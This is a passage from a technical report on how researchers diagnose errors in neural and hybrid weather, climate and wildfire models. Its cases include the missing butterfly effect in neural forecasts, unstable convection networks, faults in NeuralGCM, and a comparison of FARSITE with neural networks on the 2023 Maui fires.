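*S*_t and *S*_f are the reanalysis and the forecast, rescaled so that temperatures, winds and pressures count equally. The gradient of *E* with respect to the starting state shows where a small change would have reduced the error. ConvCastNet has 91 input fields on a 60 by 120 grid, or 655,200 values. Testing these one at a time would take 655,200 runs, but one backward pass computes the gradient for all of them.

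For Hurricane Ian, which formed in the Caribbean in September 2022, this method showed that the forecast error depended mostly on the winds about 5 km above the Caribbean at the start of the forecast. Stronger westerly winds near 18 degrees north would have reduced the error, and so would weaker ones near 22 degrees north. Perkan and colleagues conclude that the forecast would have improved if the jet stream had started slightly further south.

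That result identifies an input and the direction to change it, which is more than Eco-Business's summary suggests is possible. But changing an input can reduce an error without removing its cause. If the network steered storms badly, moving the jet stream could compensate even if the starting winds were right. A three-degree grid is also too coarse to show the core of a hurricane.

The gradients may also have to be realistic, depending on the question. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) proposes comparing a network's gradients with those of a physics-based adjoint for the same system, and calls this check a prerequisite for relying on them. A developer who wants to know why a network went wrong needs the network's own gradients, even if they are unphysical, but someone who wants to know whether the observations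 over the Caribbean were poor needs gradients that also hold for the real atmosphere.

### Looking for physical processes inside the network

The network computes only the total change over each time step, without separate terms for clouds or radiation, so a developer who finds 0.2 degrees of surplus warming cannot look up how much each process contributed. Nudging can locate the surplus in the tropics, and gradients can link it to initial humidity, but neither can divide it between clouds and radiation.

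Some researchers are looking for a substitute in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports features with a physical interpretation, and *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) looks for features of GraphCast that match the attributes of tropical cyclones. The work is at an early stage, and *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), which proposes a new kind of autoencoder for weather models, describes their internal representations as still poorly understood. A feature that becomes active near cyclones shows that the network represents cyclones, but the feature is not a term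 in a sum, so a developer cannot check whether it adds too much heat.

Physics can also help from outside the network, through tests of properties that standard accuracy scores don't measure. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* (2026) describes how Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology took a year of GenCast's forecasts, started in 2021, and measured how much of the wind's energy at the height of the jet stream lay in patterns of each size. The energy of the smallest patterns rose as the forecasts ran, whereas in physics-based models it falls. In patterns smaller than about 400 km, the rotating and spreading parts of the wind also became equally strong, as they are in random noise.

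The test detected an error that ordinary scores had missed and localised it to a range of sizes. The evidence for its cause is weaker. Kim suspects that some of the noise from GenCast's diffusion process remains in its forecasts. But the team found the same pattern in AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's neural ensemble, which adds noise to make its members differ but does not use diffusion. The use of noise in general is therefore a more likely cause than diffusion. Training one network with different amounts of noise would test this.

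### The missing butterfly effect

The most thorough diagnosis of a neural weather model concerns an error that makes its forecasts more accurate. If small errors in the starting state doubled every day whatever their size, cutting them a thousandfold would extend useful forecasts by about ten days, and each further thousandfold cut would add ten more, without limit. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster because they begin in small, fast processes such as individual storm clouds and then spread to larger ones. Each further cut therefore adds less time than the one before, and no improvement in observations can extend forecasts beyond a certain range. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

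Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that neural weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. They ran forecasts from slightly different starting states, measured how far the winds drifted apart, and repeated the test with smaller and smaller differences. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues confirmed the result on more models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in ICON, a physics-based model, but grew slowly in the neural models, at the same rate whatever their size. When the starting differences were large, the two kinds of model behaved alike.

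The errors had several plausible causes. The architecture could be at fault, or the averaging that comes from training on squared error. Some researchers suspected the reanalysis, because each new batch of observations disturbs its natural evolution. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspected coarse training data. ERA5 leaves out small and fast processes, and most networks learn from snapshots of it that are 6 to 24 hours apart.

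To separate these causes, they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a toy atmosphere. Its 8 slow variables represent the large-scale circulation, and its 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained networks with the same architecture and the same squared-error target on different versions of its output. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all the variables, at intervals of ten, five or one of the solver's time steps.

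Like real neural weather models, the networks given only the slow variables at the longest interval forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Their errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. When the networks were given all the variables at the shortest interval, small differences grew rapidly, much as in the true system, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Only the data had changed, so architecture and squared error could not be the main cause of the missing butterfly effect. Disturbances from observations could not be the cause either, because Lorenz 96 involves no observations.

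An experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggested the same thing. They trained networks to predict past weather from present weather, which should be practically impossible because running friction and mixing backwards makes tiny errors grow very quickly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for the future. In the Lorenz 96 model, this ability disappeared when the training data were complete.

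Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested the explanation on a real model. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which its developers designed to be used together. They ran each network alone. With the 24-hour network, small differences grew slowly. With the 1-hour network they grew quickly, first at the smallest scales and then at larger ones, as in a physics-based model. But the skilful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. That range ends when the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal, for pressure patterns about 5 km up, drops to 0.6.

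The evidence from Pangu-Weather is harder to interpret than that from Lorenz 96. A 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day, each time adding error, so part of the lost skill may come from repetition. Repetition is less likely to explain the faster growth of small differences, since in Lorenz 96 a network with only the slow variables did not reproduce the butterfly effect even at the shortest step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn against calling the 1-hour network's behaviour the real butterfly effect. The network produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and its differences did not always grow fastest where it was raining, as they do in physics-based models.

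This diagnosis reached the third of the four steps, attribution, without anyone reading the network's parameters. It did depend on physics-based models for comparison and on theory to identify what to look for. A repair is harder because the absence of small-scale processes also explains much of the network's accuracy. A network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small storms on the large-scale flow without the rapid errors that simulating them would bring. Adding physical structure has not solved the problem. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale flow and learns the rest, also lacks the butterfly effect.

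A forecasting office has little reason to want this error fixed for everyday forecasts of large weather patterns. The case is less clear for warnings, because ensembles can estimate the chance of a rare event only if small differences grow realistically. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also leave open whether the missing processes help explain the networks' failures on unprecedented storms.

### Errors that come from the starting analysis

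Sometimes the forecast model is fine and the starting state is wrong. Gupta and colleagues write the two sources of error in one formula:

error(*t*) ≈ error(0) × e^((*λ* + *δλ*)*t*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which errors grow because of the atmosphere's dynamics, roughly doubling each day, and *δλ* is the extra growth caused by the model's faults. A forecaster who knows only the final error cannot tell whether it came from inaccurate initial conditions or from a faulty model.

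Developers of neural models can separate errors in the starting analysis from errors in the network by keeping the network fixed and swapping the analysis. Gupta and colleagues built HealDA, a network that estimates the state of the atmosphere directly from observations, and gave its analyses to three existing neural models without retraining them. The forecasts lost less than a day of useful range compared with those that started from ERA5. Errors grew at nearly the same rate from both starts, so most of the gap came from the starting state. Gupta and colleagues estimate that current neural analyses, including HealDA's, have about twice the error of ERA5. If errors double daily, that would shorten the useful range by about one day, which is consistent with the measured loss.

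They traced the fault further, to overfitting of the largest weather patterns and of conditions high in the atmosphere. They also found that modest changes in scoring, such as the choice of reference data, could shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, as much as the effect they were measuring. A team that scored two systems differently could easily blame the wrong component.

In 2026, ECMWF prepared to upgrade its physics-based system, which produces the neural models' starting analyses, to a version called Cycle 50r1. From 21 January to 20 March, it ran its own neural model and four external ones from both the old and the new analyses. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) report that the upgrade improved the physics-based forecasts. With the new analyses, GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS v1.1 got worse, while Pangu-Weather and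 FourCastNet were about as good as before.

The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned, which means they had a last round of training on recent analyses to adapt them to the system they would run on. Fine-tuning gives the best forecasts until that system changes. The damage was only partly visible in the averages. GraphCast's mean error over the northern hemisphere barely changed, but its six-day forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade changed the treatment of sea ice.

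Here the test located the fault, since the networks had not changed. One weakness is that the centre scored upper-air forecasts from each version against that version's own analyses, so the reference changed along with the starting conditions. However, surface forecasts, which it scored against weather stations, behaved similarly. Fine-tuning is a plausible cause, but the evidence comes from comparing five models that differ in many other ways. Testing one network with and without fine-tuning would settle the question.

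The remedy depended on who could retrain the model. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS v2, the next version of its own network, on data from both the old and new systems. It stopped running the four external models in real time, partly because of this test and partly because newer models had surpassed them. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues expect other organisations that fine-tune on ECMWF's analyses to see similar effects.

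## Weather and climate: physical models with a neural component that became unstable

When ECMWF upgraded its system, it could show that the new starting analyses had made some neural forecasts worse, because nothing else had changed. Developers can make a similar comparison within a hybrid model by running the equations without the network, or by changing the network and keeping the equations. But some hybrid models of the atmosphere run normally for days or months and then produce impossible winds or temperatures. Researchers have often found the part responsible and a change that keeps the model running, but they have rarely established why it failed.

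### Replacing one process with a network

A climate model must simulate decades, so its cells are usually at least 25 km wide. Thunderstorms are smaller than that, yet they carry heat and moisture from the surface to the upper atmosphere, a process called convection. Conventional models estimate the effect of convection with approximate formulas, which are among the largest sources of uncertainty in climate projections. Models with cells of about 4 km represent storms more directly but are too slow to simulate decades. Modellers can instead train a neural network on a short run of such a model and replace the formulas in the coarse model with it.

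The two parts exchange values at every time step. For each column of air, the equations supply the temperature and humidity at every level, along with a few other quantities such as the temperature of the sea surface. The network returns a heating rate *Q*₁ and a moistening rate *Q*₂ for every level, and the model adds them to its own terms:

change in heat = effect of the large-scale winds + *Q*₁

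change in moisture = effect of the large-scale winds + *Q*₂

The heating alters the pressure, the pressure alters the winds, and the winds bring new air into the column. The network then receives the result as its next input.

In an offline test of such a network, developers give it stored inputs and compare its outputs with stored answers. In a coupled test, they run the whole model with the network in place. Only the coupled test shows what happens when the network's errors change its own inputs.

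An invented example shows how a network can score well offline and still make the coupled model unstable. Suppose a layer of air is *T*′ degrees warmer than normal. In the real atmosphere, storms and winds together cool it by 0.3*T*′ per day. With the network in place, it warms by 0.2*T*′ per day, so the network's heating is wrong by 0.5*T*′ per day. If *T*′ is typically 1 degree and storm heating typically varies by 5 degrees per day, the offline score *R*², the share of the variation that the network reproduces, is 1 − 0.5²/5² = 0.99. In a coupled run, however, a 0.1-degree departure grows to 0.1 × e^(0.2 × 30), or about 40 degrees, in 30 days.

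### How Brenowitz and colleagues found the growing waves

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, examined neural networks from two sources. One, here called the tropical network, learned from an 80-day simulation of an ocean-covered tropics with 4 km cells. The model coupled to it crashed after six days. The others, here called the embedded-cloud networks, learned from a climate model that runs a small cloud simulation inside every cell. One of these ran stably for years. Another, with the same architecture but a harder training set and less tuning, crashed within 2 to 15 days in every run.

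The networks passed a check of their physics. Brenowitz and colleagues sorted columns of air by two properties that control storms: the moisture at middle levels and how strongly the lower air resists rising. Like the simulations they were trained on, the networks produced much more rain in moist columns, and the tropical network produced deeper storms where the air resisted less. The one warning sign was that the unstable embedded-cloud network heated and moistened the air too much in conditions that favour deep storms.

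To explain the crashes, Brenowitz and colleagues assumed that each began as a small disturbance, for which a linear approximation of the network is enough. They computed how much each output changes when each input changes slightly from a typical state of the air, the tropical average. The results form a matrix, in which one entry might be the extra heating 5 km up when there is slightly more moisture 12 km up.

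They then connected this matrix to simple equations for gravity waves, which are ripples that form when air rises and buoyancy pulls it back. The equations follow small disturbances in moisture *q*, heat *s* and vertical wind *w*:

∂*q*/∂*t* = − × *w* + *Q*₂′

∂*s*/∂*t* = − × *w* + *Q*₁′

∂*w*/∂*t* = buoyancy − *w*/(5 days)

*Q*₁′ and *Q*₂′ are the network's responses to the disturbance, which come from the matrix. For a wave of a given length, with *k* equal to 2π divided by the wavelength, the three equations reduce to one:

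d**x**/d*t* = *T*(*k*) **x**

Here **x** lists *q*, *s* and *w* at every level. Each eigenvalue *λ* of the matrix *T* corresponds to a wave pattern that keeps its shape as it grows or fades. The real part of *λ* is the growth rate, and the wave's speed is −Im(*λ*)/*k*. A positive growth rate means that the network and the wave strengthen each other.

The tropical network produced many such waves. One, about 6,300 km long and moving at 44 metres per second, grew at 1.29 per day, doubling every 13 hours. At that rate, a disturbance would grow about 2,300-fold in the six days before the crash, although the assumption of a constant growth rate would fail well before then. The wave's vertical structure matched no known form of storm organisation.

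Some stationary waves also grew, even in a version that did not crash, and one resembled a real process in which moist regions become moister. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore associated crashes with waves that both grow and move faster than about 5 metres per second. They suspect that these waves push the air into states outside the training data, where the network extrapolates and can predict heating without limit. Random forests cannot predict unlimited heating because they average over training examples, and they seem to be more robust when coupled to a physical model.

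### Removing the upper-air inputs

Two of the researchers, Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton, had already stabilized the coupled model in 2019 by training the tropical network without upper-atmosphere temperature and humidity as inputs. The 2020 analysis tested each input separately by setting its entries in the matrix to zero.

| Upper-air inputs kept | Highest speed of a growing wave | Coupled run |
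|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

The repair suggests that the network had learned to predict storms from one of their effects. Storms lift moisture to great heights, so a wet upper atmosphere usually accompanies heavy rain, and a network can use that correlation to predict rain very well from stored data. In a coupled run, it then predicts more storms in response to moisture that its own storms have lifted. An offline test cannot expose this mistake, because the correlation holds in the stored data.

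This explanation fits the evidence, but the repair does not prove it, because removing inputs cuts every feedback that passes through them, whichever way cause and effect run. Removing the upper-air inputs also did not fix the unstable embedded-cloud network, which still crashed after about three days. Brenowitz and colleagues speculate that this network fitted its training data imperfectly.

Brenowitz and colleagues also stabilised the network by giving it 128 randomly altered copies of each column and averaging the answers. The wave analysis, which uses only a few simple equations, predicted that the fast-growing waves would largely disappear once the alterations reached about 16%. Coupled runs of the full climate model confirmed this. With alterations of 15% or less, no simulation lasted more than 21 days, while at 20% much longer runs became possible. They do not recommend the method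 as a general repair, because such large alterations take the network outside its training data.

The analysis worked less well as an early warning. At first, the matrices for the embedded-cloud networks were so noisy that they implied growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second, even for the stable network. Averaging over altered inputs removed this false alarm. The researchers also started their analysis of the unstable network from the column where the crash had begun, which they found by tracing the failed run backwards.

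### What the diagnosis depended on

Two features of the hybrid design made this work possible. The network's inputs and outputs were temperatures, humidities and heating rates at known heights, so an expert could judge whether a response made sense. The surrounding equations were known, so the researchers could replace them with a simpler set and solve it. Developers can compute the same kind of gradients for a purely neural weather model, as Perkan and colleagues did for Hurricane Ian, but such a model has no separate wave equations to connect the gradients to.

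The hybrid design also created the fault. The developers had trained the network on stored data and joined it to the equations afterwards, so training never penalised the feedback between them. The network's good offline scores did not reveal the fault. A crash is easy to detect once the coupled model has run for long enough, which may take months of simulated time. The study demonstrates the method on a few networks and does not measure how often it would find the cause.

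### Coupled networks in 2025 and 2026

Stability remains hard to predict from offline scores. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) compares networks that replace the formulas for cloud droplets, ice and rain in the ICON model. The smallest, with 6,700 parameters, had an offline *R*² of 0.68 but stayed stable for only two simulated months. Networks with 340,000 and 1.3 million parameters both ran for ten simulated years.

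Offline scores do give some indication of how a network will behave in coupled runs. In the ICON tests, more training data improved both the scores and the stability. *climt-paraformer* (2026) describes networks that imitate a convection scheme and use several past time steps as inputs. The version that used the most past steps had poorer offline scores and also did worst in the coupled runs. Two networks with other designs crashed after 1,388 and 2,620 time steps.

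Random variation in training can also affect stability. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports coupled climate simulations that used network designs from a competition. Most designs ran stably, but with one design, only one copy crashed, in its fourth simulated year. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training, so an engineer could not explain the crash by comparing their designs.

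Some newer repairs target a suspected cause. *CondensNet* (2025) proposes that earlier networks crashed because they handled condensation unrealistically. It adds a constraint on condensation to six networks that had crashed, and all six then ran stably without further tuning. Six repaired networks are better evidence for this cause than one, but a limit on condensation might also stop an instability that began elsewhere.

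Another approach is to train the network while it is connected to the equations. *NORi* (2025), which presents a model of mixing in the upper ocean, found that training on stored data led to instability within a few time steps because noise in the data passed into the network's outputs and accumulated. *NORi* then trained its networks inside the running equations, so that training penalized accumulated errors. Most climate models cannot use this method because their software does not compute the necessary gradients.

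When developers don't know the cause of an instability, they often select a stable network instead. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) lists this as a practical option when they cannot fix the instability directly, but for a proper assessment it refers readers to coupled runs or the kind of growth analysis that Brenowitz and colleagues used.

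### NeuralGCM: a pressure drift in the equations

Google developed NeuralGCM, the hybrid that failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. The network was trained while coupled to the equations, on forecasts of up to five days, so training penalises errors that grow within that time but not those that take months to appear.

*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) linked some of the model's breakdowns to a slow drift in global average surface pressure. Running the equations without the network produced a similar drift, so the network was not solely responsible. A purely neural model could not be tested this way.

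They then held the average pressure constant, let the network adjust the pressure locally and removed a random input. All 37 test simulations stayed stable for 20 years, and 731 of 732 in a larger set stayed stable for 22. They made these changes together, and also trained several copies from different random starting points and kept the most stable one, so the results do not show how much the pressure correction contributed.

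### NeuralGCM: runaway winds near the top of the model

Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, ran another version of NeuralGCM, with 1.4-degree cells and random variation in its physics. Starting from January 1995, it broke down after about four months, with or without the pressure correction. AI agents did much of the search for the cause under human supervision.

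The search resembled the 2020 analysis, but used the full model in place of simple wave equations. The team restarted the model shortly before the breakdown and measured how quickly small disturbances grew. The network was amplifying winds near the top of the atmosphere. The team switched off some of the network's outputs and narrowed the problem to six columns of weights in the last layer, which set the changes in wind on the three highest levels. The team could find these columns among the model's 11.5 million weights because each output stands for a named quantity at a known level.

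Switching off the six columns made the winds too strong, but halving their weights prevented the breakdown for a year. Three random changes of the same size to the same columns did not prevent it. With the pressure correction added, all six edited runs stayed within broad limits for 20 years, while no unedited run did so for more than four years.

The location is less exact than this suggests, because halving the wind columns for the next three levels down also prevented a breakdown for a year. The edited model could still fail in less visible ways. In one of the first six multi-year runs, the lower stratosphere cooled to about 200 kelvin, compared with 211 in ERA5. Pantiukhin and colleagues state that their tests did not show that any edit restored a missing physical process.

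The study also examined purely neural models, which makes it a useful comparison. One of them, DLESyM, has separate networks for the atmosphere and the ocean, and its simulated Arctic was about 6 to 7 degrees too warm. Replacing the ocean network removed most of the extra warmth, while replacing the atmosphere network had little effect. Locating the fault this way required a model with separable parts, but not one with physical equations. A repair to the ocean network's weights cut the global error in near-surface temperature by 35–38%, but made summer seas around Europe too cool and summer air over the Sahel too dry.

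### NeuralGCM: large errors in the upper stratosphere

*One2N* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the most detailed version of NeuralGCM, with cells of 0.7 degrees, on 120 ten-day forecasts from 2023. Between 1 and 30 hectopascals, roughly 24 to 48 km up, the typical error in geopotential (the energy needed to lift a kilogram of air to a given pressure level) was about 24,400 m²/s². Dividing by gravity gives a height error of about 2.5 km. The two reference analyses, ERA5 and ECMWF's own, differed by only 219 m²/s², or about 22 metres.

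At the highest levels, NeuralGCM's average error had the same sign against both analyses, so the choice of reference cannot explain it. The error was already large after 12 hours and lasted through all ten days of the forecasts. Many comparisons of weather models would miss it because they use 13 standard levels, the highest of which is 50 hectopascals. NeuralGCM's forecasts were good lower down, where most weather occurs.

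Tan and colleagues left NeuralGCM unchanged and trained a second network to correct its output by predicting the difference between its forecasts and ECMWF's analyses. This cut the geopotential error between 1 and 30 hectopascals by about 90% against either reference, but after ten days the error at 50 hectopascals was 12% larger than without the correction. The correction does not feed back into NeuralGCM, so NeuralGCM still computes the same wrong values. Tan and colleagues say their comparison does not identify the physical source of the error, and hiding the error gives users less reason to look for its source.

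Other researchers have reported weaknesses at nearby heights. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that, near the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere, a 2.8-degree version of NeuralGCM responds wrongly to warming seas. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) reports that NeuralGCM struggles to reproduce slow changes in stratospheric winds. Both mention too few vertical levels and the training as possible causes, but neither confirms either one.

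The levels could also explain the geopotential error. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), the 2.8-degree version has 32 levels, equally spaced in pressure relative to the surface. Each layer spans about 31 hectopascals, so the top one contains everything from 1 to 30 hectopascals. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes how the model computes geopotential from temperature and moisture and then interpolates to standard pressure levels. If the 0.7-degree version has the same layers, it has to reconstruct more than 20 km of atmosphere from one value of each variable, which could produce a large, steady error. Developers could test this by converting an analysis into NeuralGCM's layers and back without running a forecast. If the error appeared, the conversion would be the cause, and neither the equations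 of motion nor the learned physics would need repair.

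## Fire spread: the 2023 Maui fires

In August 2023, four wildfires burned on Maui. One destroyed much of the town of Lahaina, killing 102 people and causing $5.5 billion in damage, according to *GraphFire-X* (2025). Researchers later used the four fires to compare a physics-based fire simulator, FARSITE, with two neural networks. FARSITE scored higher, but partly because it cannot simulate fire in a town. Anyone who can read its fuel map can find that limitation, whereas the cause of the networks' errors on the same fires is still uncertain.

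### How FARSITE moves a fire front

As Finney (1998) explains in *FARSITE*, the program combines a formula for the speed of a fire with a geometrical rule for its shape. Richard Rothermel published the formula in 1972, and the US Forest Service describes it as the most widely used tool for modelling wildfire behaviour. It gives the speed *R* of the fire's leading edge, called the head:

*R* = *I*_R *ξ* (1 + *Φ*_w + *Φ*_s) / (*ρ*_b *ε* *Q*_ig)

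The numerator is the heat that reaches the unburnt fuel ahead. *I*_R is the heat the fire releases per minute from each square metre, *ξ* is the share that heats the fuel ahead, and *Φ*_w and *Φ*_s add the effects of wind and slope. On flat ground, a wind term of 9 makes the fire spread ten times as fast as in still air. The denominator is the heat needed to ignite the fuel, which depends on the fuel's density *ρ*_b, the fraction *ε* that has to heat up, and the heat *Q*_ig needed to ignite each kilogram.

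FARSITE takes the fuel's properties from a map that assigns each cell a fuel model, a standard description of a type of vegetation. *Standard fire behavior fuel models* (Scott and Burgan, 2005) provides a common set for use with Rothermel's formula. The set covers grass, shrubs, timber litter and logging debris, and has separate codes for ground classed as unburnable, including one for towns.

The formula gives only the speed of the head, so for the sides and back FARSITE uses a rule that Christiaan Huygens proposed in the 17th century for light waves. It treats every point on the fire's edge as the start of a small new fire in the shape of an ellipse, and the outer boundary of all the ellipses becomes the next front. Fuel affects the size of each ellipse, while wind and slope determine its shape. If the head moves at 10 metres per minute in a wind of 4 metres per second at flame height,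 then after ten minutes each ellipse reaches 100 metres ahead of its starting point and about 4.5 metres behind it, and is about 42 metres across. If the wind turns, the ellipses turn with it, and a slow flank can become the new head.

### How a network predicts the same fire

A neural network treats the fire as an image. Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of deep learning models integrated with weather and environmental variables*, divided a square 24 km wide into 375-metre cells and marked those where a satellite had detected fire. Their networks used these maps, along with data on weather, terrain, vegetation and population density, to predict which cells would be burning 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours later. The networks learn how fires develop from maps of past fires and contain no formula for a fire's speed.

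To score a predicted map, Kim and colleagues compared it with the cells that were actually burning. Precision is the share of the predicted cells that burned, and recall is the share of the burning cells that the model predicted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a fire covers 20 cells now. Twelve hours later 10 cells are burning, 8 of them among the original 20. A model that repeats the current map has a precision of 8/20 = 0.40, a recall of 8/10 = 0.80 and an F1 of 0.53. A model that predicts 4 cells, all of them correct, has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. The second model has the higher F1 although it misses six of the ten burning cells, which could matter a great deal to someone planning an evacuation.

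### The scores in Hawaii

Kim and colleagues collected 221 Hawaiian fires from January 2012 to August 2023, leaving out the four Maui fires. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives the scores of five network designs on the test fires, over all four time steps.

| Network | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLSTM | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
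| ConvLSTM with attention | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| U-Net with attention | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| U-Net | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

An LSTM tracks changes over time, a U-Net processes the spatial pattern in an image, and a ConvLSTM does both. Attention lets a network give more weight to some places or times. The U-Nets mostly predicted that fires would keep expanding, although real fires also shrink as places burn out. The U-Nets therefore missed few burning cells but raised many false alarms.

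Kim and colleagues then ran the two ConvLSTM networks and FARSITE on the Maui fires, after retraining the networks on the input data FARSITE requires. FARSITE had higher precision and F1 than the networks but lower recall, both when the models predicted one 12-hour step at a time and when they predicted every later step from the first map.

Part of that lead came from Lahaina, where the burning area shrank sharply within 12 hours. FARSITE seemed to have predicted this, but Kim and colleagues point out that it could not run a simulation on the town's urban land at all. When they left Lahaina out, the F1 scores were almost equal:

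| Model | One step at a time | All steps from the first map |
|---|---|---|
| ConvLSTM | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| ConvLSTM with attention | 0.484 | 0.472 |
| FARSITE | 0.488 | 0.474 |

These gaps are too small to rank the models, especially since the three remaining fires burned on one island in the same month. Results can vary much more than this from fire to fire. *FireGraphNet* (Paulvannan Kanmani, Esparza and Mostafavi, 2026) tested a different network on five fires in Oregon, Washington and Colorado. The network scored 3.2 times as high as a simple distance rule on one fire and only 1.1 times as high on another.

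### What happened in Lahaina

In *The Lahaina Fire disaster*, Juliano, Szasdi-Bardales and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the fire with two physics-based models. One simulated the wind on a 100-metre grid. The other, SWUIFT, simulated how fire spreads between buildings and vegetation through radiated heat and flying embers.

In the simulation, wind blew down the mountain behind the town at more than 30 metres per second and drove the fire to the ocean within an hour of its start at 15:30. In the evening the wind over the town reversed and became very turbulent, and by 19:30 the fire was spreading north, south and east. Embers carried it across the town, and heat spread it between closely spaced houses. By 20:30, most of downtown had caught fire.

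The timing agrees with videos and witness reports, including accounts of people jumping into the sea before 18:00. Nobody had measured the wind in the area, so Juliano and colleagues could not check the simulated wind directly. They also simulated the event only once.

The reconstruction suggests why the burning area had shrunk in Kim and colleagues' data. Their maps are about 12 hours apart, and Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues give the satellite's pass times as about 13:30 and 01:30 local time. In the reconstruction, the fire spreads through the town between these passes. The later map would show Lahaina after most of its centre had caught fire, and the next would show what was still burning. The satellite probably detected little fire there because much of the town had already burned. FARSITE also predicted little, but only because its fuel map classes towns as unburnable.

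The deadliest hours passed between two images, so tests on these maps could not show whether any model would have helped people escape. The weather data, with cells about 9 km wide, were also too coarse to represent a windstorm whose edge moved a short distance inland during the evening. FARSITE and the networks both used these wind data.

### FARSITE's error, from detection to repair

FARSITE's error raised its F1 score, so the score did not reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues recognised the error because they looked at the predicted maps and knew of the limitation, which Juliano and colleagues had already reported. An analyst could have found it before any fire started by checking which cells of the fuel map had a nonburnable code. That code is also evidence of the cause, so this one check is enough for both localisation and attribution.

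Giving the town's cells a burnable code, such as shrubs, would let the simulated fire into Lahaina, but Rothermel's formula describes a continuous bed of vegetation and has no terms for a burning house that ignites its neighbour. FARSITE also simulates embers from burning trees, but that model does not cover houses. It would be better to use a model made for towns, as Juliano and colleagues did. Their fire simulation ran in 30 minutes, but the wind simulation took 12 hours on 288 processors to cover about 38 hours of weather. They think a faster version could support decisions during a fire, though the system to run it does not yet exist.

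Other researchers have found the same gap. *GraphFire-X* notes that physics-based models focus on wildland and that many learned models predict fires over whole regions, so neither kind is well suited to decisions about individual buildings. *Models of Wildland Fire and Ember Spread* (2026) reports that models combining wildland and urban fire are only beginning to account for embers.

### The networks' error

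For both the Lahaina and Pulehu/Kihei fires, the networks largely kept the initial fire area in their predictions while the real fire shrank. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models lacked data on firefighting and on detailed urban features. This explanation is plausible for Pulehu/Kihei, which crews were fighting. It is less convincing for Lahaina, where Juliano and colleagues think firefighting was probably not a factor because the conditions were so extreme.

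The choice of training fires could also explain the error. Kim and colleagues included only fires that lasted at least four days, so the training data probably contained few that largely burned out within 12 hours.

Another possible cause is the training target, which included cells that were already burning. A network can do well on such a target by copying the current map. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues tested this kind of target on Californian fires, using average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the cells that burn next above the others. A network trained to predict the whole burned area, old and new, scored 0.023. Ranking cells by their distance from the fire, with no training, scored 0.037. The same network scored 0.077 when trained only on new growth. The two versions also differed in their loss function, so the target may not explain the whole improvement. Kim and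 colleagues' networks had a different design and predicted active fire, so this result suggests a cause for their error but does not establish it.

Retraining the Maui networks with short fires included, or on new growth only, would test these explanations. Nobody can choose between them by looking up a code, as one can with FARSITE.

Kim and colleagues used a post-hoc explanation method, integrated gradients, which scores each input by how strongly the prediction responds to it. Rain, wind speed, humidity and temperature scored as highly important, and population density as the least important. But they applied the method only to cells that the networks had predicted correctly, so the scores don't explain the networks' errors. Applying it to the cells that the networks wrongly predicted would burn could show whether they were mainly copying the current fire map.

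### When a readable simulator is hard to diagnose

FARSITE's error at Lahaina was unusually easy to explain because the map ruled out fire in a whole town. More often, the simulated front is somewhat too fast or veers the wrong way, and Finney (2000) could not trace such errors to a cause. For *Efforts at Comparing Simulated and Observed Fire Growth Patterns*, he collected data on 21 fires in the western United States to test the program. He could not verify the fuel maps or wind measurements. Crews had drawn many of the fires' outlines by hand, sometimes with errors of kilometres, and had not recorded how their own work slowed or diverted the fires. Finney concluded that he could not tell from either good or bad agreement whether the model or the data was responsible. An earlier attempt, in 1982, to test Rothermel's formula on its own had ended the same way.

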